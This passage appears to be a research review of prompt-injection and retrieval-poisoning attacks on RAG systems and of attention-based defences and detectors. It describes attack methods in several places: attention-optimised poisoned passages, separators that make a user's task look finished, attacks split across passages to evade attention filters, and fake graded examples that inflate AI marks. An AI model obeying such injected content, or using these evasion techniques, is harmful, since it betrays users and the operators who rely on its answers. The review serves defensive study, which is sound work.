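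Chen and colleagues didn't test the attack on systems with a reranker, but rerankers have weakened other attacks to different degrees. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports tests on 500 Natural Questions items with Llama3-8B as the generator. A plain injected instruction succeeded on 67.2% of the questions without a reranker, but on only 2.4% and 4.6% with two rerankers. The success rate of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8% and 31.6%. These rerankers process the question and the passage together, so they can detect that an instruction has little to do with the question.

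Part of the drop came because the researchers also attached the question to every candidate passage before reranking, which cancels the advantage of poisoned passages that copy it. That step would do less against Eyes-on-Me, where the attacker doesn't know the question.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven attacks that try to push a product into a shopping assistant's recommendations. Like Eyes-on-Me, three of them use a model's gradients to search for strings of tokens, but they optimise the model's output instead of its attention. All three succeeded less than 2% of the time when they had to get through a retriever and a reranker, even though the attacker had optimised the strings against Qwen3-8B, which served as both reranker and generator.

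A reranker built on a language model can also help an attacker, because it may obey an instruction in a passage. When Yin and colleagues skipped retrieval, adding fixed instructions to product descriptions moved a product from tenth place to about fourth on average. With retrieval included, only 59% of those products still reached the reranker, because the instructions made their descriptions match the query less well. An Eyes-on-Me passage contains both optimised tokens and an explicit instruction, so a reranker might discard or promote it.

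### Whether attention caused the success

Chen and colleagues changed the text, so a higher success rate could come from some effect of the new tokens other than the additional attention. The most useful evidence is an experiment that kept the method and varied the heads it targeted. It used one trigger ("president"), one retriever, and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the generator:

| Heads targeted | Number in retriever / generator | Template bait | Model-written bait |
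|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation with success | 9 / 15 | 37.9% | 41.7% |
| Slightly wider group | 17 / 35 | 44.6% | 64.0% |
| Wider still | 18 / 55 | 16.5% | 22.3% |
| Strong negative correlation | 12 / 24 | 4.7% | 12.6% |

Most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 103, which suggests that each is based on about a hundred questions. With so few, chance could explain the difference between the first two figures for the template, but it couldn't easily explain the fall to 16.5% or the 4.7% for heads with a negative correlation.

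These results are evidence that not every optimised string of tokens would have worked equally well. The choice of heads mattered, mostly in the way we would expect if attention played a causal role. The second and third groups differ by one head in the retriever but by 20 in the generator, so the drop between them probably arose largely in the generator. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to including less relevant heads, which would compete with the important ones for a limited number of changes to the text.

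But the comparison can't show how much attention helped, because it has no row for a passage without an attractor. If such a passage succeeds about a third of the time, as the experiment on length suggests, then the template's 37.9% and 44.6% are modest gains. The two lowest figures would mean that badly aimed attractors lowered the success rate, which could happen simply because the meaningless text they add makes the passage less similar to the question. A fairer control would target the same number of heads, chosen at random.

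The success rate also depended on the text the optimisation started from. With a model-written bait, it ranged from 45% to 72% across three kinds of starting text, although the objective was the same. Some starting texts may have led to passages that drew less attention, or the tokens may have affected the answer in ways the objective doesn't measure. Attention totals for the finished passages would help distinguish these explanations.

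Chen and colleagues could have settled the matter by keeping the attractor in the prompt and returning attention in the targeted heads to its earlier level, but they did not run this test. Their experiment makes it plausible that attention to the content contributed to success, but it does not fully support their conclusion that concentrated attention "strongly shapes model behavior."

Other work on RAG gives two reasons for caution. Attention concentrates on poisoned passages even when the attacker did not try to attract it, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as a side effect of steering the model towards a chosen answer. They also explicitly decline to treat attention as a measure of cause.

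*When Context Bites* (2026) takes the opposite view, that poisoning attacks succeed by hijacking a model's attention. But its attention-based detector also recognises attacks that fail, so unusual attention to a poisoned passage isn't enough to make the model give the attacker's answer, though it may still contribute.

### Later attacks

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of Eyes-on-Me or any test of it on models released that year. The newest generator in the original experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025. All the results come from small corpora built for research, so they don't show whether anyone has used such passages against a public system.

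A few months earlier, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also described an attack that optimises attention. It maximises the attention on the attacker's text to defeat models trained to resist injected instructions.

*Chatter Attack* (2026) applies a similar objective to models that reason in writing before they answer. It aims to waste computing power by making a model keep expressing doubt about its own work. Later parts of the reasoning attended little to an early expression of doubt in failed attempts and more in successful ones, so the researchers added that attention to what they optimised. The attack doesn't target retrieved passages, and the pattern that inspired the objective is again a correlation.

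A newer attack on RAG, *InceptionRAG* (2026), spreads attention more evenly instead of concentrating it. It plants two passages among ten retrieved ones and divides the misleading content between them, which helps them get past filters that look for unusual attention. The paper reports high success rates against every generator tested. An attacker evidently doesn't need a single passage that dominates the model's attention, and such a passage may make the attack easier to detect if the operator is monitoring for one. Chen and colleagues report that two such filters barely detected Eyes-on-Me. They attribute this to the attack altering only about 10–15% of the heads.

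Researchers have begun to measure attention in larger models. *IterInject* (2026) compares how strongly Qwen3.5-27B attends to instructions hidden in software tool results when attacks succeed and when they fail. That model has more than ten times as many parameters as any generator for which Chen and colleagues optimised an attractor. But *IterInject* uses attention only to analyse its attacks afterwards, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could gain by optimising attention in a model of that size.

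## Injected instructions and the shift away from the user's request

In the *Eyes-on-Me* experiments, Llama-3.2-1B nearly always followed the injected command, even without an attractor. An ordinary sentence in a retrieved passage can therefore override the user's request.

Language models learn during training to follow instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to print a certain word, the prompt contains two requests. Many injections also put a separator before the new instruction, a phrase or set of characters that makes the user's task look finished or cancelled.

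### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction in Llama3-8B. With ordinary data, much of the attention in certain heads focused on that instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, attention in those heads shifted from the original instruction to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect.

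They also compared several types of injection, from a bare command to one preceded by a combination of separators. The more successful types left less attention, summed over all heads, on the original instruction. This is a correlation across a handful of attack types. Better separators also change the prompt's wording, so the comparison can't show that the loss of attention made the model follow the injected command.

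In these tests, the instruction came before the data. In many RAG prompts, the question comes after the passages, next to the last token, where it may hold attention more easily. But the question's tokens can then also attend to the injected command and pass information from it to later tokens.

### From attention to a detection score

Hung and colleagues turned the effect into a detector, also called Attention Tracker. To find the heads that show the effect, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as data, and gave the model an instruction to say a random word. They then made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding a basic command to ignore that instruction. For every head, they recorded the attention from the last token to the instruction, and they kept the head if

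normal mean − k × normal SD > attacked mean + k × attacked SD

where SD is the standard deviation and k is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its attention on normal data, with an SD of 0.03, and 0.30 on attacked data, with an SD of 0.04. The left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.46, so the head passes. If the attacked SD were 0.05, the right side would be 0.50 and the head would fail. The rule therefore selects heads that shift consistently as well as strongly.

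The detector then computes

focus score = average attention from the last token to the instruction, over the selected heads

If three selected heads give the instruction 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 of their attention, the focus score is the average, 0.50. If an injection lowers these values to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, the score falls to 0.15. The operator sets a threshold and rejects any input that scores below it. The model already computes these weights when it reads the prompt, so the check adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internal values.

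Hung and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.99–1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of injected tasks, and 0.97–0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. Meta's Prompt-Guard, a classifier trained on many known injections, scored 0.97 on the first and 0.75 on the second.

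In Llama3-8B, only about 0.3% of the 1,024 heads, or about three, passed the rule. Averaging over those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on the deepset data, compared with 0.821 for all heads and 0.869 for a stricter rule that left about one head.

The same heads showed the largest shifts in the made-up sentences and in both datasets, so Hung and colleagues concluded that an operator could select heads once and use them everywhere. They also found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly.

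### Later tests of the detector

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested that conclusion on AI agents, which read emails, bank records and other output from software tools. They used the same five models and the score from Attention Tracker's published code, which differs from the formula in its paper. The code divides attention to the instruction by total attention to the instruction and the data, leaving out the rest of the prompt.

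They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head. It gives a head more weight if its attention differs more consistently between clean and attacked prompts, whichever way it shifts. These were the average AUROCs, with each detector set up either on the made-up sentences or on separate examples from the test's own dataset:

| Test | Attention Tracker, made-up sentences | Attention Tracker, own dataset | AttnDA, made-up sentences | AttnDA, own dataset |
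|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short text) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool output) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool output) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker did little better than guessing on AgentDojo, where the inputs were much longer than in the deepset data. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended to the user's instruction more, not less, when an attack was present. Attention Tracker's rule discards all such heads, which may be why using AgentDojo data to select heads barely helped.

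AttnDA's score of 0.94 suggests that attention still contained useful information. But AttnDA scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the other datasets, so an operator would need labelled attacks from a similar system. The AgentDojo figures also come from only 51 samples. Kawasaki and Lee didn't test RAG, where the inputs may be longer than deepset's but less structured than tool output.

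A high AUROC can also hide many errors in practice. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) ran Attention Tracker on LLaMA3-8B with 5,000 clean and 5,000 injected prompts. It classified 83.2% of the prompts correctly, but flagged 14.0% of the clean ones and missed 19.5% of the injected ones. At these rates, if one document in a hundred contained an injection, the detector would raise about 17 false alarms for every attack it caught.

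Their own detector, Rennervate, learns from 100,000 labelled examples which patterns of attention mark a token as part of an injection. It uses attention from the opening tokens of the response, so it can run only after the model begins answering. Rennervate was right 99.4% of the time on the same test, although its training examples contained the same types of attack. On five combinations of tasks from other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% across five models. Because it labels individual tokens, it can also delete the injection and keep the rest of the document. Deleting injections reduced the attacks' success rate on LLaMA3-8B from 60.8% to 0.2%.

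### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Some injections have no effect on the model, and the focus score mainly detects those that work. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, gave two recent models 2,000 attacks each and had a language model judge whether each response did what the attacker wanted. They compared the successful and unsuccessful attacks separately with the same 1,000 clean prompts. PIShield, the other detector shown here, is a classifier trained to recognise injected prompts from a model's internal vectors.

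| Detector | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield detects injections that the model recognises as suspicious and can then refuse. A model that follows an injection has to use the injected text when it forms its response, and Attention Tracker measures something close to this use. Successful and unsuccessful attacks may also have differed in wording, length and type, any of which could affect attention.

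The result makes Attention Tracker's weaker scores in other tests less concerning. The tests by Kawasaki and Lee and by Zhong and colleagues counted every injected prompt as an attack to detect, whether or not the model followed it, so some of the attacks that Attention Tracker missed may have been harmless. An operator who wants to block harmful responses could tolerate such misses, but they would still be a problem for one who wants to find and remove hostile documents.

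### Blocking attention to the injected text

If attention to an injected instruction causes the model to obey, blocking that attention should stop the attack. *IterInject* reports such a test on 28 successful injections against Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers left the prompts unchanged and masked attention to the injected text in one range of layers at a time:

| Layers masked | Attacks reversed |
|---|---|
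| 3–27 (early) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| 31–47 (middle to late) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| 51–63 (late) | 3 of 28 (11%) |

Masking the middle-to-late layers reversed the most attacks, which is causal evidence that attention in those layers helped some injections succeed. But 19 of the 28 attacks (68%) still succeeded. The injected text could have influenced the model through the unmasked layers. Tokens after the injection could also have encoded the command in earlier layers and passed it on, just as one retrieved passage can carry content from another.

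The evidence that these layers matter most is weaker, because the gap between them and the early layers is only five attacks, which could be chance, and the test covered a single model. A defence that blocked attention only in the middle-to-late layers would have stopped about a third of these attacks.

### Defensive instructions in the prompt

Operators often add a warning to the prompt, such as a statement that the model should treat everything in a document as data. *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) examined automatic grading, where students add text to an answer to get a higher mark from a language model. The warning that attracted the most attention did not protect best, which suggests that instructions do not simply compete for attention.

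In a case study of Qwen3-4B, they averaged attention over all layers and heads. The injected text attracted more attention than the marking criteria did. They then tried three defensive instructions:

| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it received | Drop in attention to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Check the answer for hostile content | After the answer | 0.071 | about 28% |
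| Final rule on how to grade | After the answer | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The final rule received the most attention, but the statement placed before the answer reduced attention to the injection far more. Causal attention may explain this, because tokens in the student's answer can attend to an earlier warning but not to a later one. An earlier warning can therefore change how the model represents the injected text, while a later one can only compete with that text for attention. The warnings also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. It also measured protection by the drop in attention to the injection, not by the marks the model gave.

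In their wider tests on real student answers, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mark rose. Defensive instructions reduced the success rate of hand-written commands against Qwen3-4B from about 60% to 23%. Another attack contained no command, only a long list of invented examples in which answers received full marks regardless of quality. It succeeded about 84% of the time with or without the defensive instructions.

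### Learned gates on attention heads

The operator can enforce different treatment of untrusted text inside the attention calculation, rather than relying on the model to follow a warning. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Heads of Security* by labelling each token as trusted, untrusted or template. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the model's own output are trusted, while tool output is normally untrusted. Template tokens mark the turns in a conversation and include the first token of the prompt, which is the usual attention sink.

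Each head has a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for every combination of two labels: that of the token paying attention and that of the token receiving it. The gate multiplies the token's term in the softmax:

gated weight of a token = gate × e^(its score) / sum of gate × e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose an attention head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 1/1.1, or 91%, and the command gets 9%. Another head might keep its gate for untrusted text open so the model can still read the document. In an ordinary transformer, the gates cancel out if all the text has the same label, so the model behaves as it would without them.

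Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads with nine gates each, for a total of 46,080. GPT-OSS-20B has 18,432 gates, including separate ones for the extra term in its softmax. Training changes only these gates and leaves the model's original weights alone. Each training example contains a user's instruction, data with an injected instruction, and a response to each instruction. Training makes the response to the user more probable relative to the response to the injection. SecAlign, an earlier defence, uses the same kind of training but adjusts 349 million parameters in Llama-3.3-70B.

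To test the defences, Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer, an attack that trains a language model by trial and error to write injections against a chosen target. It needs no access to the target's weights. They trained several attackers against different targets and tried each on 100 new goals. The table shows the success rate of the best attacker in each case:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
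|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The attack success rates for Heads of Security may be too low. The best attackers against it had trained on models defended by SecAlign rather than against its gates. The attacker that trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only about 3% of its training attempts, which gave it little to learn from. A better starting point might produce a stronger attacker.

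A white-box attack developed against the gates reached a 50% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did against SecAlign or the undefended model. Attackers with access to a model's weights have also defeated fine-tuned defences by targeting attention.

### The effect on ordinary tasks

Gates had little effect on standard tests in which all the text was trusted. Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defence and 54.8% with gates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, when the prompt included five worked examples. SecAlign reduced its score to 16.1%, often because the model answered one of the examples instead of the actual question.

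Results were more mixed when the model had to act on untrusted text. For Llama-3.3-70B, they were:

| Test | Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Attack success rate | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Attack success rate | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

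On AgentDyn, the gates stopped most attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. Some of the benchmark's tasks involve helpful instructions in outside content, which the gates can't distinguish from hostile ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B lost little on the same test. Under attack, it completed 47.3% of tasks without a defence and 45.9% with one version of the gates.

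Most gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but some increased it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that the heads with increased attention help the model notice injections, and tested this by asking GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any injected instructions. With only those heads' gates switched on, it reported 28.2% of injections, compared with 11.0% for the undefended model. The full defence makes the model less likely to obey injections, but with all gates on it reported only 3.1% of them.

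### Raising attention to the user's instruction

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces InstABoost, which strengthens the instruction instead of weakening untrusted text. It multiplies attention to the instruction by the same constant in every head. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the instruction and 0.8 to everything else. Multiplying the 0.2 by 5 makes it 1.0, and rescaling the total from 1.8 back to 1 leaves the instruction with 1.0/1.8, or about 56%. Dividing the 0.8 by 5 instead, then rescaling, would give the same result.

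InstABoost matched or outperformed other ways of steering a model's behaviour on a benchmark of 15 tasks. The paper reports that some earlier methods of this kind make a model focus too much on the instruction, which harms its writing, and that InstABoost has this problem less. It suggests that boosting only selected tokens, or adapting the constant to the situation, could improve the method.

Shilov and colleagues did not compare their gates with InstABoost, but they did test a close relative, a single fixed gate that reduces attention to untrusted text equally in every head. The percentages in the first column below show what remained of the untrusted text's weight before rescaling. All the results are for GPT-OSS-20B under attack:

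| Attention to untrusted text | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks successful | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Cut to 24% in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Cut to 9% in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Cut to 4% in every head | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
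| Learned gates | 59.6% | 1.1% | 45.9% | 3.9% |

A moderate cut improved both measures, so even a crude change in attention can help. A cut large enough to stop nearly all attacks also removed information the model needed for the task. Learned gates avoided much of this loss by treating heads differently. InstABoost may face a similar trade-off, but it also raises the instruction above other trusted text, such as the answer so far. These results are therefore only a rough guide to how it would perform. It is simpler, though, because an operator only needs to mark the instruction and choose one constant.

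A RAG system could easily use gates, because its software inserts the retrieved passages and can label them as untrusted. The gates would probably help only against injected commands. They are designed to let the model keep using untrusted text as a source of facts, so they would probably not stop a passage that contains no command but names the wrong chief executive.

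## How one passage changes the way others are read

Shilov and colleagues' gates give every retrieved passage the same label, so they can't separate a poisoned passage from the benign ones next to it. This matters because a poisoned passage can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing how the model represents the benign passages after it.

### How false content gets into a benign passage

Many RAG experiments cut Wikipedia into 100-word passages, which often start in the middle of an article. Suppose a benign passage begins "He has led the company since 2019", and the passage before it in the prompt names the wrong person. In an early layer, the token "He" may attend to that name and take in its value vector. When the model later attends to "He" while generating the answer, it may pick up the false name.

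Changing one passage changes the keys and values of all the text after it (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024, *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*). Deleting a poisoned passage after the model has processed the prompt may therefore not remove all of its influence. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*) found this effect with a model's stored reasoning, although the text they kept also contained the attacker's answer.

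The indirect route affects only the passages that come after the poisoned one. If the system lists its best matches first, a highly ranked poisoned passage can therefore affect most of the others.

### The SDAG mask

The defence that Dekel and colleagues propose, Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), blocks attention between passages in every layer and head. A token may attend to an earlier token, or to itself, only if at least one of these conditions holds:

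- the token receiving attention is in the operator's instructions
- the token paying attention is in the question or the answer
- both tokens are in the same passage.

The table shows the mask for two passages of two tokens each (A1, A2 and B1, B2), followed by a question token, Q. Each row shows where one token can attend. A dash marks a later token, which the causal rule already blocks.

| Token paying attention | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Q |
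|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | – | – | – | – |
| A2 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| B1 | blocked | blocked | yes | – | – |
| B2 | blocked | blocked | yes | yes | – |
| Q | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

SDAG blocks only four links. The question's tokens can still attend to both passages, so a poisoned passage can still affect the answer directly. The method needs no training, but the operator must be able to change the model's attention mask, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

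### Results with one poisoned passage

Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three retrievers (E5, Contriever and BM25). They took 1,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned passages by the PoisonedRAG method, and in the main tests the researchers put them straight into the retrieved set. These were the results on Natural Questions with E5 and one poisoned passage among five:

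| Generator | Attack success, ordinary attention | Attack success, SDAG | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 41% | 17% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen | 50% | 25% | 29% | 36% |
| Mistral | 55% | 26% | 32% | 40% |

SDAG at least halved the attack success rate, but accuracy rose much less. For Llama, attack success fell by 24 percentage points while accuracy rose by 4, a gain that was not statistically significant. The model often replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong one, which could have come from a benign passage or from its memory.

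The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because two appendix experiments that appear to repeat the Llama condition give success rates under SDAG of 25% and 27% instead of 17%. The benefit was also smaller when the attacker had to get the passage retrieved. In that setting, the success rate fell from 32% to 22% for Llama, from 35% to 21% for Qwen and from 36% to 23% for Mistral.

SDAG also lowered attack success on a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 39% to 18%. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, the rate fell from 51% to 36% on Natural Questions and from 84% to 44% on HotpotQA.

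Two tests gave the attacker more information. In one, the attacker saw the benign passages and wrote a poisoned passage that overlapped with them. In the other, the attacker saw SDAG's earlier answer and could write a passage to contradict it. SDAG still held both attacks to about 18%, compared with 40–44% under ordinary attention. Eyes-on-Me optimises text to attract attention, which neither attacker did. SDAG may be less effective against that kind of attack because it still lets the question attend to the poisoned passage.

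### Results with several poisoned passages

The protection weakened as the number of poisoned passages grew. With Llama, E5 and ten passages in the prompt, the attack success rates were:

| Poisoned passages out of ten | HotpotQA, ordinary attention | HotpotQA, SDAG | Natural Questions, ordinary attention | Natural Questions, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 28% | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 77% | 50% | 47% | 24% |
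| 3 | 82% | 67% | 55% | 43% |

Under ordinary attention, a single poisoned passage produced most of the attack's effect. Under SDAG, the attack's success rate depended much more on the number of poisoned passages, as if each passage had a more equal influence on the answer.

When several passages independently give the same false answer, blocking attention between them can't help, but a filter that looks for suspiciously similar passages can. With three poisoned passages, one such filter, RAGDefender, reduced attack success on HotpotQA to 38% alone and 26% combined with SDAG. It didn't help against a single poisoned passage among five, which has no near-copies for the filter to detect. The attack succeeded on 70% of questions with the filter and 68% without it, compared with 41% under SDAG.

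### Does SDAG protect the benign passages?

Dekel and colleagues attribute much of the problem to harmful interactions between poisoned and benign passages. But in their main tests with one poisoned passage, they put it last, next to the question. No benign passage could attend to it from an earlier position, even under ordinary attention, so SDAG can't have worked in those tests by protecting the benign passages from it.

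A further experiment on Natural Questions varied the position. These are the average attack success rates over the nine combinations of generator and retriever:

| Position of the poisoned passage | Five passages, ordinary attention | Five passages, SDAG | Ten passages, ordinary attention | Ten passages, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 39% | 50% | 24% |
| Last | 57% | 42% | 52% | 32% |

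A poisoned passage placed first can affect every benign one. If SDAG worked mainly by preventing this, it should have helped far more when the poisoned passage came first than when it came last. With five passages, SDAG lowered the attack's success rate by 16 points when the poisoned passage was first and 15 when it was last. With ten, the reductions were 26 and 20 points. Protecting benign passages may therefore explain a few points of the improvement in longer prompts, but most of it seems to have another cause.

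SDAG may stop benign passages from interfering with one another. An appendix test fits this explanation, although the researchers designed it to show that the poisoned passage does harm. They computed the internal vectors of a benign passage in the full prompt, once under ordinary attention and once under SDAG. They then masked all the other passages, had Llama answer with each set of vectors, and recorded the probability of the first token of the correct answer. This probability averaged 0.049 with vectors from ordinary attention and 0.060 with vectors from SDAG, a statistically significant difference.

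So the benign passages did support the correct answer less after attending to other passages. But if the poisoned passage was last here too, the harm must have come from other benign passages. The test also favours SDAG, because the model reads a single passage in isolation, and SDAG had already computed that passage's vectors that way. Repeating the test without a poisoned passage in the prompt would show how much of the difference the attack caused.

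### The effect of an unfamiliar mask

SDAG might also work because the mask is unfamiliar. The models were trained with ordinary attention, so they may be less able to use the vectors that isolated passages produce. They might then rely less on every passage, including the poisoned one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, studied this effect in Llama-3.1-8B without any attacks. They split the retrieved text into pieces that couldn't attend to one another. In prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the average score on four question-answering datasets fell from 61.3 with ordinary attention to 59.3 with four pieces, 53.5 with eight and 45.0 with 64. The later tokens that read the isolated pieces spread their attention unusually widely, which the researchers measured as

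entropy = −sum of (attention weight × log of attention weight)

Entropy is 2.3 (using natural logarithms) when ten tokens have equal weights, and zero when one token has all the weight. Adding a short shared prefix that every piece could attend to lowered the entropy and recovered some of the lost performance. In SDAG, the operator's instructions already serve as such a prefix because every passage can attend to them, so its mask is probably less disruptive.

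Even so, Dekel and colleagues found that SDAG lowered accuracy when there was no attack. When they gave the models HotpotQA questions with only the passages needed to answer them, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. After brief fine-tuning with the mask on 1,000 examples, accuracy rose to 92%, 79% and 80%.

The recovery suggests that the models could learn to use isolated passages and that unfamiliarity caused much of the loss. But the experiment did not include, for comparison, a model fine-tuned on the same examples with ordinary attention. Llama's rise to 92%, well above its original score, probably reflects training on HotpotQA as well as adjustment to the mask.

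Ma and colleagues did include this comparison. They isolated passages to save computing time, not to prevent attacks, and measured the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training and attention | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary attention | 68.4% | 62.0% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| Original model, isolated passages | 42.1% | 42.9% | 48.3% | 66.5% |
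| Fine-tuned, ordinary attention | 74.8% | 73.2% | 61.5% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuned, isolated passages | 72.3% | 72.2% | 60.4% | 75.1% |

Isolating passages from one another lowered the original model's scores by 9 to 26 points. The fine-tuned model scored at most 2.5 points below a model trained on the same data with ordinary attention, so most of the initial loss came from unfamiliarity with isolation. However, *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models of this kind still have serious trouble with information at the start of an isolated block.

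SDAG's benefit probably doesn't come entirely from making the model rely less on passages overall, because accuracy without attacks fell by only 3–7 points, while attack success on Natural Questions fell by 24–29. The mask might instead make the model spread its attention more evenly, as Zhang and colleagues observed. This would do little harm when all the passages support the correct answer, but it would weaken a single poisoned passage that normally dominates four or nine others. It would also fit the rise in attack success under SDAG as the number of poisoned passages increased.

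Dekel and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models only without poisoned passages. Attacking these models would help to settle whether SDAG protects a model mainly because its mask is unfamiliar. If SDAG still reduced attack success in a model fine-tuned with the mask, compared with one fine-tuned on the same examples with ordinary attention, unfamiliarity could not be the main reason. If the benefit disappeared, the training that restores accuracy would also remove the protection.

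### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, separates passages more completely. The model answers the question once for each passage, with only that passage in its context, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only one of these answers. The system then combines them.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. If nine benign passages give one option a lead of more than one vote, a single poisoned passage can't change the winner. Free text is harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to handle this:

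- **Keywords.** The system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer from the rest. With ten informative answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two of them. With five or fewer, one was enough, so a lone poisoned passage could get its keyword through.
- **Next-token probabilities.** The system adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give each possible next token, and normally picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "Everest" has a total of 5.2 from nine benign passages and the runner-up has 2.1. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token, so "Everest" still wins.

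These limits make it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with such a proof. The calculation requires the benign passages and the correct answer, so it measures performance on a test set and can't certify an answer to a new question. For Llama-2-7B, with 100 Natural Questions items and one poisoned passage among ten, the results were:

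| Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | PoisonedRAG success | Injected instruction success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages in one prompt | 57% | – | 33% | 38% | 93% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 56% | 31% | 55% | 9% | 10% |
| RobustRAG, next-token probabilities | 53% | 36% | 51% | 5% | 6% |

RobustRAG's accuracy under attack stayed close to its normal level, whereas SDAG recovered little accuracy on the same dataset. The two experiments used different models and passages, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But RobustRAG has an advantage by design because it caps how much one passage can contribute. Under SDAG, all the passages still share the same softmax, so one with high enough scores can receive nearly all the attention.

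The cap protects only when a minority of the passages are poisoned. Certified accuracy fell as Xiang and colleagues added poisoned passages, and reached zero when five of the ten were poisoned. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in tests with Mistral-7B. Putting several passages in each group can restore accuracy lost by isolating them, but it lowers certified accuracy because one poisoned passage then corrupts its whole group's answer.

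### Questions that need several passages

Isolation is most likely to cause problems when no single passage contains the answer. Dekel and colleagues give the example of asking which city is home to the university where Albert Einstein was a professor. One passage names the university and another gives its location. Under SDAG, the question and answer tokens can still attend to both. Under RobustRAG, each run includes only one of them unless they are in the same group. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones.

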